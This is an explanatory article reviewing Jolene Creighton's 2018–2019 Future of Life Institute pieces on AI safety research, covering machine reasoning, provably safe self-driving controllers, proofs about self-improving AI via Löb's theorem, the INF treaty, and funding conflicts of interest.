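# Jolene Creighton's writing on AI safety research for the Future of Life Institute

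## Creighton's career and the articles written for the Future of Life Institute

Jolene Creighton is an American science editor and writer. In 2018 and 2019, Creighton wrote articles for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded in 2014 that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies such as artificial intelligence (AI) and nuclear weapons. Most explain one researcher's work on AI safety to a general reader, usually through an interview. Several focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that could handle a broad range of problems, including ones its designers did not foresee.

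Before writing for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), Creighton taught writing at the University of Southern Mississippi, co-founded the science site From Quarks to Quasars in 2012, and in 2015 became founding editor-in-chief of Futurism, a science and technology news site. Futurism published Creighton's *OpenAI Wants to Make Safe AI, but That May Be an Impossible Task* on March 18, 2018, four months before Creighton's first FLI article. In December 2020, the news site Interesting Engineering announced Creighton as its editor-in-chief. Creighton has also been executive editor of nft now, a publication about digital collectibles.

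### The bylined articles

FLI credits Creighton as an author on its pages without giving a job title. The credit covers at least eight articles:

- July 27, 2018: *Machine Reasoning and the Rise of Artificial General Intelligences*, an interview with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University.
- August 30, 2018: *Governing AI*, on a research program at Oxford.
- October 23, 2018: *Trump Pulls US Out of Nuclear Treaty*. The credit for this one comes from Revathi Kumar (2018), in *FLI October, 2018 Newsletter*, where the title differs slightly.
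- December 13, 2018: *How to Create AI That Can Safely Navigate Our World*, an interview with André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University on proving that machines such as self-driving cars are safe.
- February 5, 2019: *The Breakdown of the INF*, on the collapse of the same nuclear treaty.
- March 19, 2019: *The Unavoidable Problem of Self-Improvement in AI*, the first half of an interview with Ramana Kumar, a safety researcher at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind.
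- March 21, 2019: *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*, the second half.
- August 14, 2019: *How Can AI Systems Understand Human Values?*, on the work of Kaj Sotala, a researcher in Finland.

None of the eight articles is about autonomous weapons, FLI's January 2019 conference on AGI, or the Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of an earlier FLI conference.

### The grants program

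Six of the eight articles concern research that FLI had helped to fund. In *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), the charity evaluator GiveWell reported that by August 2015 Elon Musk had given the institute $10 million to distribute to researchers studying the future risks of advanced AI. This was a large sum for the field. GiveWell estimated the yearly budgets of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, two of the few groups already working on the problem, at about $1 million each. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, also contributed to FLI's program.

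FLI chose the recipients through a competition. Tegmark (2015), in *AI safety research on NPR*, named two of the winners, the roboticist Manuela Veloso and Tom Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Conn (2015), in *From the WP*, reported 37 recipients.

The institute then published a series of articles about the projects. The series was running by September 2017, when FLI published *Explainable AI* (2017), an interview with the computer scientist Dan Weld. Creighton was one of several people who wrote for it. Tucker Davey, whom FLI's *Beneficial AGI Participants* (2019) describes as a writer, editor and researcher for the institute, wrote the interview with Owain Evans, *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment* (2018). The articles served partly to report publicly on the grants. For instance, FLI's page on *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*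 has an interview directly below the summary of the funded project.

This arrangement has an inherent conflict of interest. A funder that profiles its own grantees wants them to look like good choices, and the grantees have reason to present their results well. Conn noted that Francesca Rossi, one of the 37 recipients, also sat on FLI's scientific advisory board.

FLI discloses at the end of the Selman interview and *Governing AI* that the article belongs to a series on its grants, and names Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project as donors. The Platzer, Kumar and Sotala articles have no such disclosure, although FLI recommended grants of $200,000 for Platzer's project *Faster Verification of AI-based Cyber-physical Systems*, $36,750 for Kumar and $20,000 for Sotala.

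The omission does the most harm in Ramana Kumar's case. Creighton introduces Kumar as a DeepMind researcher, so a reader would naturally take the work for DeepMind's. But *AI Researcher Ramana Kumar* (Revathi Kumar, 2016) shows that FLI had listed the project among its grants when Kumar was still a PhD student at Cambridge. Platzer tells Creighton that the group's software is a "gigantic, quantum leap" in reliability and more rigorous than anything else in the area, but the article includes no comment from anyone outside the group. The Sotala article includes a favorable outside assessment from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but *AI Researcher Kaj Sotala* (Revathi Kumar, 2016) lists a contact email address at the same institute.

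The articles still differ from advertising in that they acknowledge limits of the funded work. Creighton reports that Kumar's team did not finish the proof it set out to build, and Sotala calls the proposal in the article preliminary. These admissions all come from the grantees, though, and no outside researcher criticizes the funded work in any of the six articles.

### *Governing AI*

Of the six, only *Governing AI* deals with politics. Its subject is the Governance of AI Program (GovAI), which grew out of a research center under the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom directed the program together with the political scientist Allan Dafoe. Creighton borrows from a podcast interview with Dafoe a division of the field into three sets of questions:

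- which paths the technology could plausibly take;
- how companies, governments and other groups will pursue their own interests in AI, and what dangers follow;
- what a good system for governing advanced AI would look like, and which values it should embody.

Jade Leung, a GovAI researcher, described the current projects to Creighton. One examined China's AI capabilities, official policy and thinking about safety, and had already led to a report, *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, in March 2018. Another studied how private firms would deal with governments. The reasoning was that only private firms, among prominent actors, had announced that they wanted to build AGI, so a plan covering only states would leave out the people doing the work. Leung also mentioned models of technology races and a survey of where the world's AI talent and hardware were.

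Leung acknowledged that the program had no recommendations firm enough to give governments, because too much remained uncertain, and that much of the effort went into working out which questions to ask. Dafoe expected a much larger research community within two years.

Creighton ends with a stronger claim than either of them makes, that the lack of forecasts is "precisely why we must significantly invest in AI strategy research." She has a point, since putting the work off is risky if nobody knows how much time is left. But uncertainty about timing cannot show that this kind of research would help, and Leung leaves that question open. The sentence also calls for spending on the sort of work FLI was funding, so it helps that the disclosure comes right after it. FLI later changed the title, which had described the article as a look at the quest to regulate AI, and added a note that the article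 is not about regulation.

### The nuclear treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which took effect in 1988, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, both nuclear and conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Creighton's October 2018 article covered President Trump's plan to leave the treaty and closed with a warning from the European Union about a new arms race. The longer article of February 2019 came four days after the United States announced it was suspending the treaty, a step Russia had followed within a day.

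Creighton first considers whether Russia was to blame. The accusation depended on one missile, the 9M729, which would breach the treaty if it could fly more than 500 kilometers. The United States said the violations had begun by 2014 but had not published its evidence. None of the American policy experts Creighton interviewed disputed the breach, but many objected to the US response. Martin Hellman, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at Stanford who studies nuclear risk, argued that countries should negotiate over violations and consider leaving a treaty only if talks fail. An abrupt exit would also give North Korea and others more reason to distrust American promises.

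In January 2019, Russian diplomats offered to display their missile system if the United States did the same with its launchers in Romania, which Moscow regarded as a violation. The Americans refused, saying that an inspection under Russian control would not give them the access they needed, and insisted that Russia destroy the missiles.

Creighton then turns to China, which had never joined the treaty. Mark Fitzpatrick of the International Institute for Strategic Studies thought China was the "real reason" for the American exit. A report for Congress put China's inventory at about 2,000 ballistic and cruise missiles, 95% of which the treaty would have banned. Creighton counters that China has about 280 nuclear warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 6,000 each. This doesn't answer the report, because the treaty also covered conventional missiles and the concern in the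 report was how many missiles China had and how fast it could fire them. Pranay Vaddi of the Carnegie Endowment gives a better reply in the same article. He argues that putting new American missiles in Asia would be politically difficult and could start a missile race, so the United States should consult its Asian allies before leaving the treaty.

The complaint about China predated the Trump administration, and Russia shared it. According to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *RIP INF*, senior Russian officials began to object in the early 2000s that other countries, including China, could have missiles that Russia could not. Creighton leaves this out and so presents a concern of both governments as an American motive.

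Two details in the article are wrong. Creighton writes that the treaty led to the "immediate" elimination of 2,692 missiles, but destroying them took three years, under on-site inspection. Creighton also applies the six-month notice period to the suspension, when it applied to withdrawal, as Angela Merkel's remarks in the article imply. The treaty ended on August 2, 2019, the date Creighton gave. A larger fear was that no limits on nuclear arsenals would remain once the New START treaty expired in 2021, but the two governments extended it to February 2026.

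Creighton quotes more than a dozen people here and lets Vaddi respond directly to the argument about China. Her AI interviews contain nothing comparable. But the range of opinion is narrower than the number of people quoted suggests, because none of the outside experts defends the suspension, leaving Trump and his officials to do so.

### Four terms in the AI articles

In the first Kumar interview, Creighton describes AGI systems as able to take on problems that nobody considered while designing them. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), who thank both Kumar and Sotala for comments, define AGI more strictly in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, as a system that "equals or exceeds human intelligence in a wide variety of cognitive tasks." A system that could attempt any office job but did them all badly would fit Creighton's description but not this definition. Creighton does not use the term consistently,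 and treats AGI and human-level AI as the same stage in the Selman interview.

*Value alignment* is the problem of making an AI system act according to human goals and values. Part of the difficulty is finding out what those values are. Davey gives Evans's example of someone who promises to clean the house but goes out instead after a last-minute invitation from a friend. A system that learns by watching cannot easily tell whether this person had a moment of weakness or really values living for the moment.

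The other two terms come from mathematics and computer science. A *theorem prover* is a program that helps build mathematical proofs and checks every step. It accepts a new line only if the line follows from already accepted lines by one of a fixed set of logical rules. Creighton introduces theorem provers as tools for safety work, but mathematicians also use them in pure mathematics.

A *correctness proof* is a mathematical proof that a system, as described by a model, always meets a stated requirement. Take a program f that sorts lists. The requirement R is that the output contains the same entries as the input, in increasing order. Testing the program on a million lists leaves every other list unchecked. A correctness proof covers them all, by establishing that

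for every input x, if x satisfies the assumptions A, then f(x) satisfies R.

In the Platzer interview, Creighton defines such a proof as one showing that a system always produces the correct output for any given input. She uses almost the same words in the second Kumar interview three months later. The definition leaves out the assumptions A and the model. This hardly matters for a sorting program, since A need include little more than the assumption that the input is a list. But it matters a great deal for a car, because a proof that the car always stops in time might assume a braking force that the brakes may not deliver on an icy road.

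## Two funded research projects: Bart Selman on machine reasoning and André Platzer on provably safe machines

Creighton's first article for FLI, an interview with Selman, opens with the common complaint that machine learning systems aren't intelligent because they find patterns in existing data and use them to make predictions, usually for a single task. Creighton names the roboticist Rodney Brooks as one of the researchers who hold this view. Selman describes reasoning as combining separate pieces of information to reach a conclusion or learn something new.

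In the article's example, people watching a soccer match can recognize the players, and so could the AI of 2018. People who see someone in a soccer outfit cycling down a city street can also infer that the cyclist plays soccer, which Creighton thought the AI of the day probably could not do. This is abductive inference, which means choosing the explanation that best fits the evidence. It requires background knowledge about who wears soccer outfits, and it can be wrong, since the cyclist may be a fan in a replica shirt.

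The example does not separate the two abilities very well. A program would give the same answer without combining any facts if it had learned to link the clothes with the label "soccer player" and to ignore the bicycle. The article also relies on the premise that humans do not typically reason through pattern recognition, but a doctor who recognizes a rash at sight is reasoning that way.

### What complexity theory can forecast

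Selman used computational complexity theory, which studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, to predict how machine reasoning would develop. Creighton describes the theory as a way to identify "the easiest, and therefore most probable, areas of advancement." According to Revathi Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Bart Selman*, the project aimed to determine whether, and how fast, AI could surpass human level in different kinds of cognition. FLI recommended $24,950 for the project.

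The standard example of a hard problem is satisfiability, which means deciding whether n yes-or-no variables can be filled in so that every statement in a given list is true. There are 2ⁿ combinations, so each added variable doubles the work for a program that tries them all. Twenty variables give about a million combinations. Three hundred give about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Cleverer methods exist, but every known one still takes exponentially many steps in the worst cases.

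Typical problems are often much easier than the worst case. Suppose the statements form a chain: A is true, if A then B, if B then C, and so on through a million variables. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ combinations, but a program that follows the chain finishes in about a million steps. Practical problems, such as checking the design of a computer chip, contain many forced steps of this kind, and good programs use them to save time.

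Selman gave an example in a later podcast, the Future of Life Institute's *Bart Selman on the Promises and Perils of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a warehouse. In complexity theory, the general puzzle is at least as hard as satisfiability, and traditional planning programs could manage only about 100 pushes. Selman's group trained a neural network that solved puzzles needing 1,500 to 2,000. Yet the network had no general concept of a corner. It would push a box into a corner, where the box stays stuck, unless it had encountered that particular corner in training. A human player works out in about a minute that corners trap boxes. Worst-case analysis would not have predicted the network's success or its trouble with corners.

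The article's evidence for rapid progress is Selman's estimate that the best reasoning programs of 2018 could combine "millions" of facts, while those of 25 years earlier could combine about 200 or 300. If we take the figures as 2.5 million and 250, that is a 10,000-fold rise, or a doubling roughly every 1.9 years. Creighton calls this exponential growth, but a steady gain of 100,000 facts a year would fit the two figures equally well.

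The figures are more useful as evidence about hard problems. If each fact were a yes-or-no variable and programs had to try every combination, a computer 10,000 times faster could handle only about 13 more facts. A rise from hundreds to millions means that new methods let programs avoid this worst case.

### Selman's forecast in late 2026

Selman's forecast in the article does not follow from any of this theory. Selman expected machines to be "very much lacking in understanding" ten years later (2028), but thought they would probably have a young adult's knowledge in twenty or thirty years (2038 to 2048). In the Future of Life Institute podcast, Selman put AGI 20 to 25 years away, but also mentioned having learned never to say that deep learning can't do something.

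Mathematics has since moved much faster than that. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI (2026) published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The company's models found the proof on October 18, 2026, and a version in the theorem prover Lean followed the next day.

Earlier that month, OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in complexity theory. The result implies that for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving satisfiability. Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

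It is hard to describe the systems behind these proofs as very much lacking in understanding, at least in mathematics. The results are also evidence against the idea that AI will advance first on the easiest problems. Finding proofs is very hard in the worst case, yet it is one of the areas where AI has advanced most.

Evidence from ordinary research work points the other way. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, gives models tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and holds them to the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two leading models at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found in November that none of six models met the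 employee standard on any task. The six included the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's overall index of AI capabilities. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans.

Selman's forecast about knowledge was too cautious. The leading models already have more factual knowledge than any young adult, at least twelve years before the earliest date in the forecast. The deadline for the prediction about understanding is 2028, and that prediction is harder to judge because the article doesn't define understanding. Epoch's findings partly support it, but the proofs are evidence against it.

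Selman's remark that machine cognition is "disjointed" and does not match human cognition has held up better than the dates. Even the leading models differ in their strengths. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but 164 on the software engineering index, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

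The contrast between prediction and reasoning has held up less well. Creighton reports Selman's view that more human-like reasoning would require a break with traditional pattern recognition. But today's leading models are neural networks that first learn to predict text and then get better at long arguments by practicing on problems with checkable answers. Learning to predict turned out to be a good first step toward machine reasoning. The older logical methods still matter, because a theorem prover can check every step of what a network proposes.

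### Proofs that include the physics

Platzer's work has a similar division of labor. Creighton's December 2018 interview with him is about cyber-physical systems, machines such as self-driving cars in which software controls physical motion. A self-driving car has to respond safely to situations nobody listed in advance, which favors sophisticated software that can learn. But the more sophisticated the software, the harder it is to prove its choices are sound. Platzer told Creighton that the simplicity behind predictable behavior is "somewhat at odds" with the flexibility AI needs.

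Whether "brake now" is the right decision depends on the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle, so a safety proof has to cover the car's motion as well as its software. KeYmaera X, the theorem prover that Platzer's group built, therefore works with hybrid systems, which are mathematical models that combine a program's discrete decisions with continuous motion described by differential equations. In the model, the controller makes a choice, the car moves for a short time, and the cycle repeats any number of times.

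Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, give a deliberately simple example. Picture a car p meters from a wall, with the wall at position 0. The controller sets the velocity v directly and will get another turn within T seconds. It may choose any v for which

p + Tv > 0.

After t seconds the car is at p + tv, which lies between p and p + Tv. Both are positive, so the car cannot reach the wall during this cycle. It also begins the next cycle at a positive position, so by induction it never hits the wall. If p is 10 meters and T is half a second, the car may approach the wall at any speed below 20 meters per second.

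The method eases the trade-off because the rule leaves the choice of v open. The proof covers every controller that obeys the rule, so a learning system can choose freely among the permitted actions. Creighton writes that Platzer wants to make learning agents more complex while verifying their safety, but leaves out this step. Without it, a reader can't easily see how a proof could cover software that keeps changing.

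### Why 2,000 lines matter

A mistake in a theorem prover's code can make it accept a false proof. In Platzer's earlier prover, KeYmaera, a mistake in any of some 66,000 lines could have caused this error. KeYmaera X is about as large overall, but Platzer told Creighton that only 2,000 lines, or 3% of the old figure, could now cause it.

The reduction comes from a different design. *Implicit and Explicit Proof Management in KeYmaera X* (2021) explains that when a prover has many built-in rules, programmers must implement each rule and all its side conditions correctly. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), the critical core of KeYmaera X consists of little more than word-for-word copies of the logic's axioms and a mechanism for substituting expressions into them. Everything else, including the automatic search for proofs, is outside the core. A bug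 there may stop the program from finding a proof, but the core will still reject an invalid step. Platzer says this allows the automation to be "much more courageous."

Besides the 2,000 lines, a user has to trust the separate solvers that KeYmaera X uses for real-number arithmetic, since proofs about moving machines usually end in such arithmetic. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* notes that some arithmetic procedures produce proofs that a core could check, but only the old prover uses them, because they cannot handle problems with many variables.

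The article also leaves out the best evidence that the technique works on real machines. Revathi Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Andre Platzer*, reports that the original KeYmaera had helped analyze the safety of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The analysis took considerable effort, and the FLI project aimed to reduce the effort such work requires.

### A braking car on ice

Suppose a car is traveling at speed v and brakes with constant deceleration b. It takes v/b seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so its stopping distance is

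v²/(2b).

A car traveling at 20 meters per second (72 km/h) and braking at 5 m/s² needs 40 meters to stop. If the car reacts instantly, a controller that begins to brake more than 40 meters from a parked truck is provably safe.

On ice, braking may fall to 2 m/s², and the car then needs 100 meters to stop. If it starts braking 40 meters from the truck, it will hit the truck at √(20² − 2 × 2 × 40), or about 15.5 meters per second (56 km/h). The proof is still correct, but its model assumes stronger braking than the car can achieve on this road.

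The car could assume the weaker brakes everywhere, but then it would have to leave 100 meters on dry roads too. Platzer's answer, described in the interview as the next stage of the research, is to give the machine several models and let it switch between them. The driver ahead might be looking for a parking spot, hurrying somewhere or about to change lanes. Platzer told Creighton that the car should comply with the models that may best explain reality.

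Two months later, Fulton and Platzer (2019) published a stricter version in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*. The machine starts with a set of models, each with its own safety proof, and takes only actions that are safe under all of them. After each action, it drops any model that is inconsistent with what happened. In the braking example, the car would leave 100 meters to stop until a touch of the brakes slowed it at more than 2 m/s². It could then drop the ice model and use the 40-meter rule.

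This is safer than following the most likely model, because an unlikely model still restricts the car until the evidence rules it out. Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated cruise-control task with 1,000 training episodes. It had no safety violations and 204 fewer crashes than an earlier method from Platzer's group.

The safety theorem requires that one model in the original set be accurate. If the road were even slicker, with braking of only 1 m/s² and a stopping distance of 200 meters, observation would eliminate both models. The basic algorithm allows an action if it is safe under every remaining model. With no models left, every action passes this test, so the car loses its protection in conditions that neither model describes.

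A practical system would need to notice such cases in time and have a fallback for them. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, warns that no method can be guaranteed to detect all novelty. In one experiment, a network trained on six classes of images placed many images from four unfamiliar classes among the familiar ones. *Research Projects of André Platzer* describes a related difficulty, the mismatch between theoretical models and real machines, whose sensors and actuators are imperfect.

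### Neural networks at the controls

Research in 2025 and 2026 made clearer progress on another part of Platzer's program, proofs about machines controlled by neural networks. Prebet and colleagues used KeYmaera X to prove that a car following a more detailed braking rule never hits the car ahead, however long the trip. They accounted for uncertainty about the brakes by including a range of braking strengths in one model instead of switching between several models.

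They then trained a network to drive in a highway simulator. It rarely encountered hard braking during training. In tests where the car ahead made emergency stops and the network's car had only the weakest permitted brakes, the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. It never crashed when a monitor replaced its unsafe choices with a safe fallback.

Prebet and colleagues also tried to prove a network safe without a monitor. They trained a second network with more emergency stops, and it completed 1,000 test runs without a crash. But a verification tool that searched the range of possible inputs found 11,059 regions in which the network could choose an unsafe action, and simulations based on those regions produced thousands of crashes. These failures, which the test runs had missed, are a better argument for proof over testing than anything in the 2018 interview.

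The same project had a problem similar to the icy road. The proof assumed that the "brake" command slows the car, but in the simulator's default setup, the command only lowered a target speed by one step. A car traveling at 10 with a target of 20 would get a new target of 15 and speed up. The researchers could change the simulator's settings to match their model, but nobody can do that with a real road.

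A safety proof for such a machine has two parts. One shows that the network meets some requirement, and the other shows that any controller meeting that requirement keeps the whole machine safe. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on drug delivery, describes how an earlier method called VerSAILLE obtained the second part from KeYmaera X and applied it to aircraft collision avoidance. But Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* that researchers still had to join the parts by hand. Daggitt and colleagues brought both parts into a single theorem prover and proved that a medical device with a neural controller stays safe for an unlimited time, whereas fully automatic tools usually cover only a limited period.

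These guarantees still depend on assumptions. In another example, Daggitt and colleagues prove that a car with a neural controller never leaves the road in a crosswind. The proof applies only if the wind shifts by no more than 1 unit per time step and the position sensor is never off by more than 0.25.

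## Ramana Kumar on AI systems that improve themselves

Platzer's proofs let a controller learn, but the safety rule that limits it stays fixed. The two March 2019 interviews with Ramana Kumar are about AI systems that could rewrite any part of themselves, including such a rule.

### Training and self-improvement

Kumar accepts that ordinary training is a kind of self-improvement, since a system gets better at its task. Creighton gives the example of DeepMind's AlphaZero, which mastered Go, chess and Japanese chess this way but could not change its own design. To gain new kinds of skills, or to produce more advanced AI agents, systems at that time needed people to supply new code and a new training algorithm. In true self-improvement, the system would supply these itself.

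In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves itself and so becomes better at making further improvements. Kumar considers this a plausible route to AGI, but mentions others, such as running existing methods on faster hardware or copying a human brain into software and speeding it up. Kumar says an AGI built by any route could still improve itself. The article gives no reason, but an AGI would, by definition, be able to handle AI research.

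Creighton turns this into the claim that recursive self-improvement is an "innate characteristic" of AGI. That goes too far, because a system might be able to do the research but lack the computers, access to its own code, or any goal that requires a better version of itself.

### Possibility and speed

Creighton writes that recursive self-improvement will "quickly lead to an exponential growth" in a system's intelligence, and reports that Kumar finds the scenario entirely plausible. Kumar bases this view on the assumptions that highly competent agents can exist in theory and that a sequence of local improvements can lead to them, but neither assumption concerns how quickly this would happen.

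Suppose ten improvements lead from today's system to a highly competent one, each doubles the system's ability, and the first takes a year. If each later improvement takes half as long as the one before, all ten take just under two years. If each takes a year, growth is exponential and all ten take ten years. If each takes twice as long as the last, because researchers use up the easy ideas first, all ten take 1,023 years. Kumar's assumptions hold in all three cases.

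Kumar calls the assumptions "mostly uncontroversial," but the second could be false. A system that accepts only changes that help immediately could get stuck, like a climber who only steps uphill and ends up on a small hill, unable to reach the mountain without first going down.

### Bans and approved changes

It is hard to know that a change is safe if nobody can predict what the change will be. One answer is to forbid AI systems from producing other AI systems. Kumar rejects this because it gives up the goal of building an agent that can build another agent too capable for people to check directly. This objection only describes what Kumar wants to build, so it gives readers who would rather do without such agents no reason to change their minds.

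Another answer is to permit only approved kinds of change, such as software updates and memory upgrades. Kumar objects that this avoids the core problem and that vetting is very hard. He says that preventing even one kind of modification would take such a deep understanding of self-improvement that this understanding would probably be enough to solve the whole problem.

Later work partly supports this. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) applies Rice's theorem, a result about the limits of analyzing programs, and concludes that no general algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary change to a program is an improvement. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies a similar limit on comparing an agent with its proposed replacement. But a vetting rule doesn't have to decide every case, because it can reject whatever it can't check. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*,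 Amin proposes such a rule, which requires every self-modification to come with a proof.

Kumar's own earlier work contains a counterexample. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015), the paper behind the second interview, describes an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. A simple restriction keeps it safe: the system installs an update only if the update leaves the replacement mechanism and its proof checker unchanged and a proof shows that the update behaves safely until the next replacement. The designers then have to establish only once that the checker is reliable. Approving this limited kind of change is much easier than approving changes to the mechanism itself.

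Kumar's claim is more convincing for an agent that acts in the wider world. Such an agent could write a new program on another computer without using its own update mechanism, and anyone enforcing a ban would have to recognize every indirect way of doing so.

### Parents and children

In the second interview, Creighton distinguishes a safe system from an ethical one. She calls a system safe if it reliably brings about the desired outcomes, whatever they are. Kumar says that much of the technical problem is the same for any choice of outcomes. The 2015 paper supports this, since its proofs use a property called Safe but the method works for almost any property a user puts in its place.

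The separation helps only once someone has specified the desired outcomes exactly. In *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, slides for an FLI conference, Kumar and Fallenstein (2017) call proofs about AI in general "premature" because it was still unclear what to prove.

Kumar then describes self-improvement as involving two agents, a parent and the child it turns into. The child may create another child, and the first agent's effects include everything its descendants do. Creighton concludes that people need to understand all possible child agents. They can do this without examining each one, because a proof can cover every child that meets some condition, as Platzer's proof about the car and the wall covers every controller that obeys the speed rule.

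### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

Suppose a child must prove that an action is safe before taking it. To rely on this, the parent has to know that whatever the child proves is true. This can involve self-referential reasoning, because the child may use the same proof system as the parent.

Call the system T. Its axioms must be ones that a program could list, and it must be strong enough for basic arithmetic. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem then states:

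If T is consistent, T cannot prove that T is consistent.

A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including "this action is safe" for every action. Creighton quotes Ramana Kumar on the theorem but leaves out this explanation. A nearly identical sentence on FLI's 2016 grant page, written by Revathi Kumar, includes it in parentheses. Creighton's own account of why the project was needed also follows that page closely but doesn't mention it.

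Löb's theorem describes the parent's difficulty more directly. For any statement S:

If T proves "if T proves S, then S," then T proves S.

Gödel's theorem follows from Löb's theorem. Let S be "0 = 1." Then "if T proves S, then S" means that T never proves 0 = 1, so T is consistent. If T could prove this, then by Löb's theorem T would also prove 0 = 1.

Now let S be "action a is safe," where a is something the child might do:

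1. The parent reads the child's code and proves in T that the child will do a only if T proves S.
2. To conclude that a is safe if the child does it, the parent would like to use the rule "if T proves S, then S."
3. By Löb's theorem, T proves this rule only if T already proves S.
4. So the parent must be able to prove a safe without relying on the child, and the same goes for every other action the child might take.

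This defeats the purpose of building the child, which was to find good actions that the parent could not work out in advance.

### Weaker children

A simple way around this problem is to give each child a weaker system than its parent's. The series starts with a system T₀. T₁ is T₀ plus the rule that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same rule about T₁, and so on. A parent that uses T₁₀₀ can trust a child that uses T₉₉, which can trust a child that uses T₉₈. After 100 generations, the agent uses T₀ and has no rule that lets it trust a successor. Each child also accepts fewer proofs than its parent, even though it is meant to be an improvement.

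The designers could start at a trillion instead. An adviser made a similar suggestion in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), which covers work from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Fallenstein worked. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, replied for MIRI that a large finite number helps in a sense but misses the point, because the researchers wanted to know why the best models of abstract reasoning cannot handle reasoning about themselves and were not trying to run such an agent.

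### Model polymorphism

In their paper, Fallenstein and Kumar implement another partial solution, model polymorphism, in which every generation can use the same rule. This approach relies on strongly inaccessible cardinals, infinite sizes so large that the usual operations of set theory cannot reach them from anything smaller. If one exists, it provides a model in which all the axioms of HOL, the higher-order logic they use, are true, so HOL is consistent. HOL cannot prove that such a cardinal exists, so this has to be an extra assumption.

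Let A(t) be the assumption that t of these cardinals exist, one inside another. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v of a system, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. A system may install v only if it has a proof that

for every t, A(t) implies Safe(t, v).

Fallenstein and Kumar showed that if HOL proves this statement, then for every t, A(t + 1) implies Safe(t, v). Trusting the proof requires one extra cardinal. This is offset because installing the child uses up one update, so a parent that has to stay safe for t + 1 updates needs its child to stay safe for only t. If the parent behaves safely before its first update, then for every t, A(t) implies that the parent is safe for t updates. This is what the rule requires of a new version, so the child can repeat the argument for its own child.

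Creighton writes that model polymorphism requires proof that an action is safe "only" for an arbitrary number of steps, not for all future uses. This makes the demand sound weaker than it is, because a proof that leaves t open covers every finite number of updates. To rely on such a proof, people outside the system must accept the assumption A(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar note that this follows from a stronger assumption that is not unusual in set theory, the existence of a Mahlo cardinal.

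### What the team finished

The 2015 paper left building a self-modifying system to future work. With FLI's grant, Kumar and Fallenstein tried to build one in Botworld, a simulated grid in which robots can build, inspect, reprogram and destroy other robots. They wanted a robot that could turn itself into a provably safe robot of the same general design, where "safe" might mean that some other robot is never destroyed.

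In the design, a sophisticated program called the suggester would propose a command, along with a proof that the command was no worse than a default. A simple program called the verifier would check the proof and carry out the default if the proof failed. Only the verifier had to be trustworthy, much as only the small core of KeYmaera X has to be.

Creighton reports Kumar's view that the proof was a massive undertaking and that the team built much of the necessary infrastructure, but gives few details. According to the Kumar and Fallenstein slides, by January 2017 the team had a formal description of Botworld and the design of the agent, but had only partly finished the proof that the design works and the library for model polymorphism. One difficulty was that the suggester's proof had to contain its own copy of Botworld, and the software slowed down disproportionately as definitions were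 added. Kumar and Fallenstein estimate that more than 25 person-years had already gone into the underlying tools and that a working agent would take another four, which FLI's grant was far too small to pay for.

Much of this work probably takes less human effort now, since AI systems can write long formal proofs, as OpenAI's did in October 2026. People still have to decide what "safe" should mean for a real system.

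The article also leaves out criticism that was public by 2016. The outside expert in Open Philanthropy's reviews thought the 2015 paper was the first to support such a tower of self-reasoning, to any chosen depth, in a general-purpose theorem prover, but noted that nobody had yet applied the method to an actual self-updating program. Two of Open Philanthropy's own advisers doubted that practical AI would face the problem. One expected AI agents to use logic where it helped without basing all their reasoning on proofs.

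Soares agreed that people probably wouldn't be able to prove strong claims about the AI systems they build. He still thought the research was useful, because informal methods that approximate an unworkable way of reasoning probably won't work well either.

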